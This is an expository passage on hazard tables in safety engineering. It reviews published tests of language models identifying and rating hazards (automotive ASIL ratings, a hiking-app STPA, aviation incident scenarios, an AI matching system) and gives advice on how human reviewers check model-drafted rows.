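A hazard table leaves a record that others can check. If a company claims after an accident that nobody could have foreseen it, or that everyone had considered the risk and accepted it, an investigator can see whether the hazard was listed, who accepted it and what evidence they had. This is a strong argument for hazard tables, but it depends on someone outside the team reading them. Some companies would rather not write a table because it leaves this record.

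An auditor could tell the two kinds of table apart fairly quickly by picking ten rows at random and asking what the team changed because of each one, and which test showed that the change worked. If the team made no changes and ran no tests, the table served only as paperwork.

The second step is to count how many of the product's last 20 incidents had a row in the table before they happened. If only four did, the team is missing most of the hazards that matter, however carefully it scored the ones it listed. A company could publish that count without revealing the hazards, and it would be better evidence of whether these tables work than anything now available.

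## Can language models fill in the table?

A language model can write a plausible hazard row in seconds, which appeals to companies that find hazard analysis too slow. In published tests, models have been fairly good at suggesting hazards but bad at rating them. The largest of these tests comes from the car industry, where engineers have completed enough hazard tables to compare a model's answers with theirs.

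### 3,000 rows from the car industry

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 rows that certified safety engineers had written in workshops on real projects. Every row concerns the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. The rows differ in the maneuver, road, weather, speeds and who else is nearby.

The researchers gave nine models 1,000 of these situations and two tasks. In the first, the model described the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. In the second, it rated the risk, wrote a safety goal and estimated how long the car could tolerate the fault. The risk ratings are the three from the automotive hazard table:

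| Rating | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E0: the situation almost never arises | E4: the situation is common |
| Controllability | C0: drivers can generally cope | C3: fewer than 90% of drivers could usually avoid the harm |

A fixed table in ISO 26262 converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, means ordinary quality management (QM).

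In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 meters ahead. The engineers rated it S3, E4 and C1, which add up to 8, or ASIL B. A model gave the same S and E ratings but gave C3 instead of C1, apparently because it did not account for how much room the driver had to stop. That one wrong rating raised the total to 10, or ASIL D, which is two levels higher.

### Good descriptions, bad ratings

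Given three completed rows as examples, all nine models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, scoring between 0.956 and 0.999 out of 1. This task is fairly easy because the situation already lists the other road users. No model scored above 0.200 (roughly 1.8 on the original five-point scale) on the causal chain from the malfunction to the accident.

The models usually got the malfunction right but left out circumstances that affect the risk, such as a bend or a slippery road. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 meters ahead, while the model put the car on a straight road and omitted the distance. The published summary of that case gives the distance but not the slope, so the model may have been marked down for omitting a detail it was never given.

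For the ASIL, Wu and colleagues mainly report a measure called macro-F1. For each level, F1 combines precision (P), the share of the model's answers at that level that are right, with recall (R), the share of the true cases at that level that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. If 80 of 100 hazards are QM and the other 20 are A, B or C, a model that always answers QM is right 80% of the time. Its F1 is 0.89 for QM and zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is 0.22.

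GPT-5.5 achieved the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261. A few simple rules without AI scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. One rule rates severity as S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases the rating on the difference in speed. On controllability alone, the rules scored higher than 13 of the 18 combinations.

Disagreement among engineers can't explain scores this low. The most accurate model configuration matched the engineers' ASIL in only 53.3% of cases. Two engineers reviewed each row and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest, though they would probably have agreed less often if each had started from a blank row instead of checking existing entries.

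### Written reasoning made dismissals more common

Wu and colleagues also asked each model to write out its reasoning before answering. This made the most dangerous kind of error much more common. Across the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C hazards that the models dismissed as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

| Model | Macro-F1, examples only | Macro-F1, with reasoning | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, with reasoning |
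|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.217 | 0.178 | 31.2% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.208 | 0.187 | 25.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 | 23.7% | 53.3% |

Accuracy rose for at least six of the nine models, while macro-F1 fell for seven, probably because QM is a common answer in the data and a model that gives it more often will be right more often overall. A team that chose its prompt by accuracy could therefore choose one that dismisses more real hazards. Written reasoning did help with one task, estimating how long the car could tolerate the fault, where eight of the nine models improved.

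The benchmark covers only one malfunction, so models might do better or worse on brakes or steering. Another language model graded the written descriptions, although its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs, and the ASIL results don't depend on that judge. The nine models are older than today's strongest, which may well rate hazards better. The prompts contained only examples and a short description of the format, and adding the standard's full definitions of each rating might have helped.

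### 1,159 hazards for a hiking app

Models look more useful for thinking of hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested stakeholders (people and organizations the chatbot might affect), then what each valued, what each could lose, and which hazards could cause each loss. This produced 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

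The model then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising. One was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without such a systematic analysis. The model also proposed 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard the researchers looked at, but some were impractical.

The count of 1,159 makes the analysis look more thorough than it was, because many entries restate each other. For example, the value "personalization" became the loss "lack of personalization", which led to the hazard that the app does not personalize its recommendations effectively. Another of the 50 hazards, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard. Merging also put a trampled meadow and a hiker caught in a storm in the same row, although they need different severity scores,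 so an analyst would have to separate them again.

Hong and colleagues present this as an illustration. They didn't compare it with an analysis by people working alone, so the example doesn't show how many hazards the model missed. They also warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that those without safety training may analyze hazards more superficially.

### Scenarios linked to real incidents

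A reviewer can check a suggested hazard more easily if it comes with evidence that something similar has happened. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a generator built around NASA's collection of voluntary, confidential incident reports. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a declared emergency. The model fills in fields for the weather, light, flight phase, human factors and so on, then writes an account of how they combined. HaGen links each scenario to the most similar real reports. These links show that a similar incident has happened, but the model didn't necessarily get the idea from those reports.

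The researchers set aside 1,993 of 9,964 reports for testing. They tried three small models, with and without three example reports in the prompt, and with and without further training on 1,000 reports. Each of the 12 configurations produced 200 scenarios. A scenario counted as invalid if it broke the format, used a value not on the list or had the wrong outcome. The share of invalid scenarios ranged from 4% to 98%.

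They chose the configuration with a 13% failure rate over the one with 4% because its scenarios were closer to real incidents, with an average distance of 0.54 instead of 0.80. This distance is one minus the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across the two reports. For example, if two reports have 14 entries each and share nine, the distance is 1 − 9/19 = 0.53.

In a second version, an ordinary search algorithm chooses the fields and the model writes only the story. This eliminated invalid combinations and made the quality of the stories more consistent. The algorithm gives higher scores to combinations with precedents. It calculates the share of a combination's individual conditions that have occurred at least once with the chosen outcome, does the same for pairs and any larger groups, then adds up the shares. If icing and darkness have each preceded an emergency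 landing but never together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a maximum of 2.

This score is not a probability, because one precedent counts as much as a thousand. It also favors familiar accidents over new ones, and the reports under-represent catastrophes. Mascia and colleagues leave the severity rating to human analysts, and no experts judged whether the scenarios were realistic.

The second version would suit Khlaaf's template well. Software could step through all 36,176 combinations of categories for one application, and a model could write a row wherever it finds a plausible hazard. People would still have to review the rows. If the model wrote one for only 1% of the combinations, and each took ten minutes to review, this would take about 60 hours.

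### A test on an AI system

In *From Output to Process*, Morozumi and Hayashi (2025) tested language models on CrossConnect, an AI system whose problems the researchers already knew. CrossConnect had paired up 28 participants in a Japanese broadcaster's project and explained each match. The researchers gave 23 models a description of the system and asked each model three times for 25 risk scenarios, for a total of 1,725. They then counted how many matched incidents in the project's records.

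The share ranged from 9.3% for o4-mini to 58.2% for Llama 4 Maverick Turbo, and was only 16.0% for GPT-4o. The better models found specific problems, such as a bug in the matching algorithm that had occurred. More varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more technical terms were not associated with better results, so a reviewer can't judge a row's quality by how professional it sounds.

These scores measure the share of each model's scenarios that matched an incident, not how many of the incidents the model found. A model that described the same bug in 14 of its 25 scenarios would score 56% even if it missed every other incident. A good warning about something that hadn't happened yet would not count as a match.

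One person also rated every scenario, and some of the judgments are hard to reconcile. The published rules exclude an intruder on the developer's home Wi-Fi as a generic IT risk, but the paper praises a scenario about malware on the developer's home computer for fitting the system. Morozumi and Hayashi think the best models succeeded by breaking the system into parts before looking for risks, but they inferred this partly from the quality of the scenarios. One model they put in that group, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked only 14th.

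Earlier tests on other systems also had mixed results. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one in which 64% of a model's responses contained something useful, and another in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios that models wrote made sense. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA.

Models may also miss hazards that arise when several small problems combine. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five older models readings from several sensors. The models almost always noticed when one reading passed its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several were high but still within their limits. A model can therefore go through every combination of categories and still overlook the danger in one of them.

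### What a reviewer should check first

Reviewers should make their own list of hazards before they see the model's. Siddique argues that people who start from a model's draft spend their time checking what is there instead of looking for what is missing, and doubt any hazard the model left out. In an illustration with assumed numbers, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. The draft, and the tighter schedule that comes with it, cut the engineer's ability to find what the model missed to about a tenth of normal. Together they find

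0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 68%

which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the model for gaps, the figure is 90%.

Nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering, and the result depends on their size. With the same starting figures, the draft would do no harm if the engineer kept at least two-thirds of their usual ability to find what the model missed. But making a list before reading the draft takes little effort, so it is a sensible precaution even if Siddique's numbers are too pessimistic.

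The reviewer should first check the rows that the model rated lowest or suggested dropping, because a dismissed hazard gets no further attention, while an overrated one wastes money. At the rate in the car benchmark with written reasoning, the model would dismiss 41 of every 100 hazards that needed special measures. In cybersecurity, too, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models consistently rated risks lower than senior and specialist experts did.

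Asking several models, or one model several times, is a poor substitute for this check. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a model simulating a panel of experts gave estimates that varied less than those of real experts. The smaller variation could reflect genuine agreement or blind spots shared by the simulated experts.

Next, the reviewer should look for missing circumstances. For the hospital assistant described earlier, a model might write "a nurse approves a dangerous draft" and leave out the fact that nurses have only 45 seconds to review each draft. The sentence would be true, but it wouldn't help the reader see why the error happens or how to prevent it.

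The reviewer should then ask what evidence supports each probability letter. People also find likelihood hard to estimate, but a model given no test results or incident records has no basis for choosing a letter. It is better to leave the field blank until someone has run a test. The reviewer can deal with duplicate rows last, because they mostly waste time.

The tool can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis and identifies hazards such as a model call that nobody logged, results attributed to different model versions, and a report issued with unresolved errors. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS warns that when a model is simply asked to "list hazards", its answers are often hard to trace to their inputs. The institute has built a tool in which engineers check the model's work at set points. A team without such a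 tool can at least record the model version, the prompt and the person who accepted each row.
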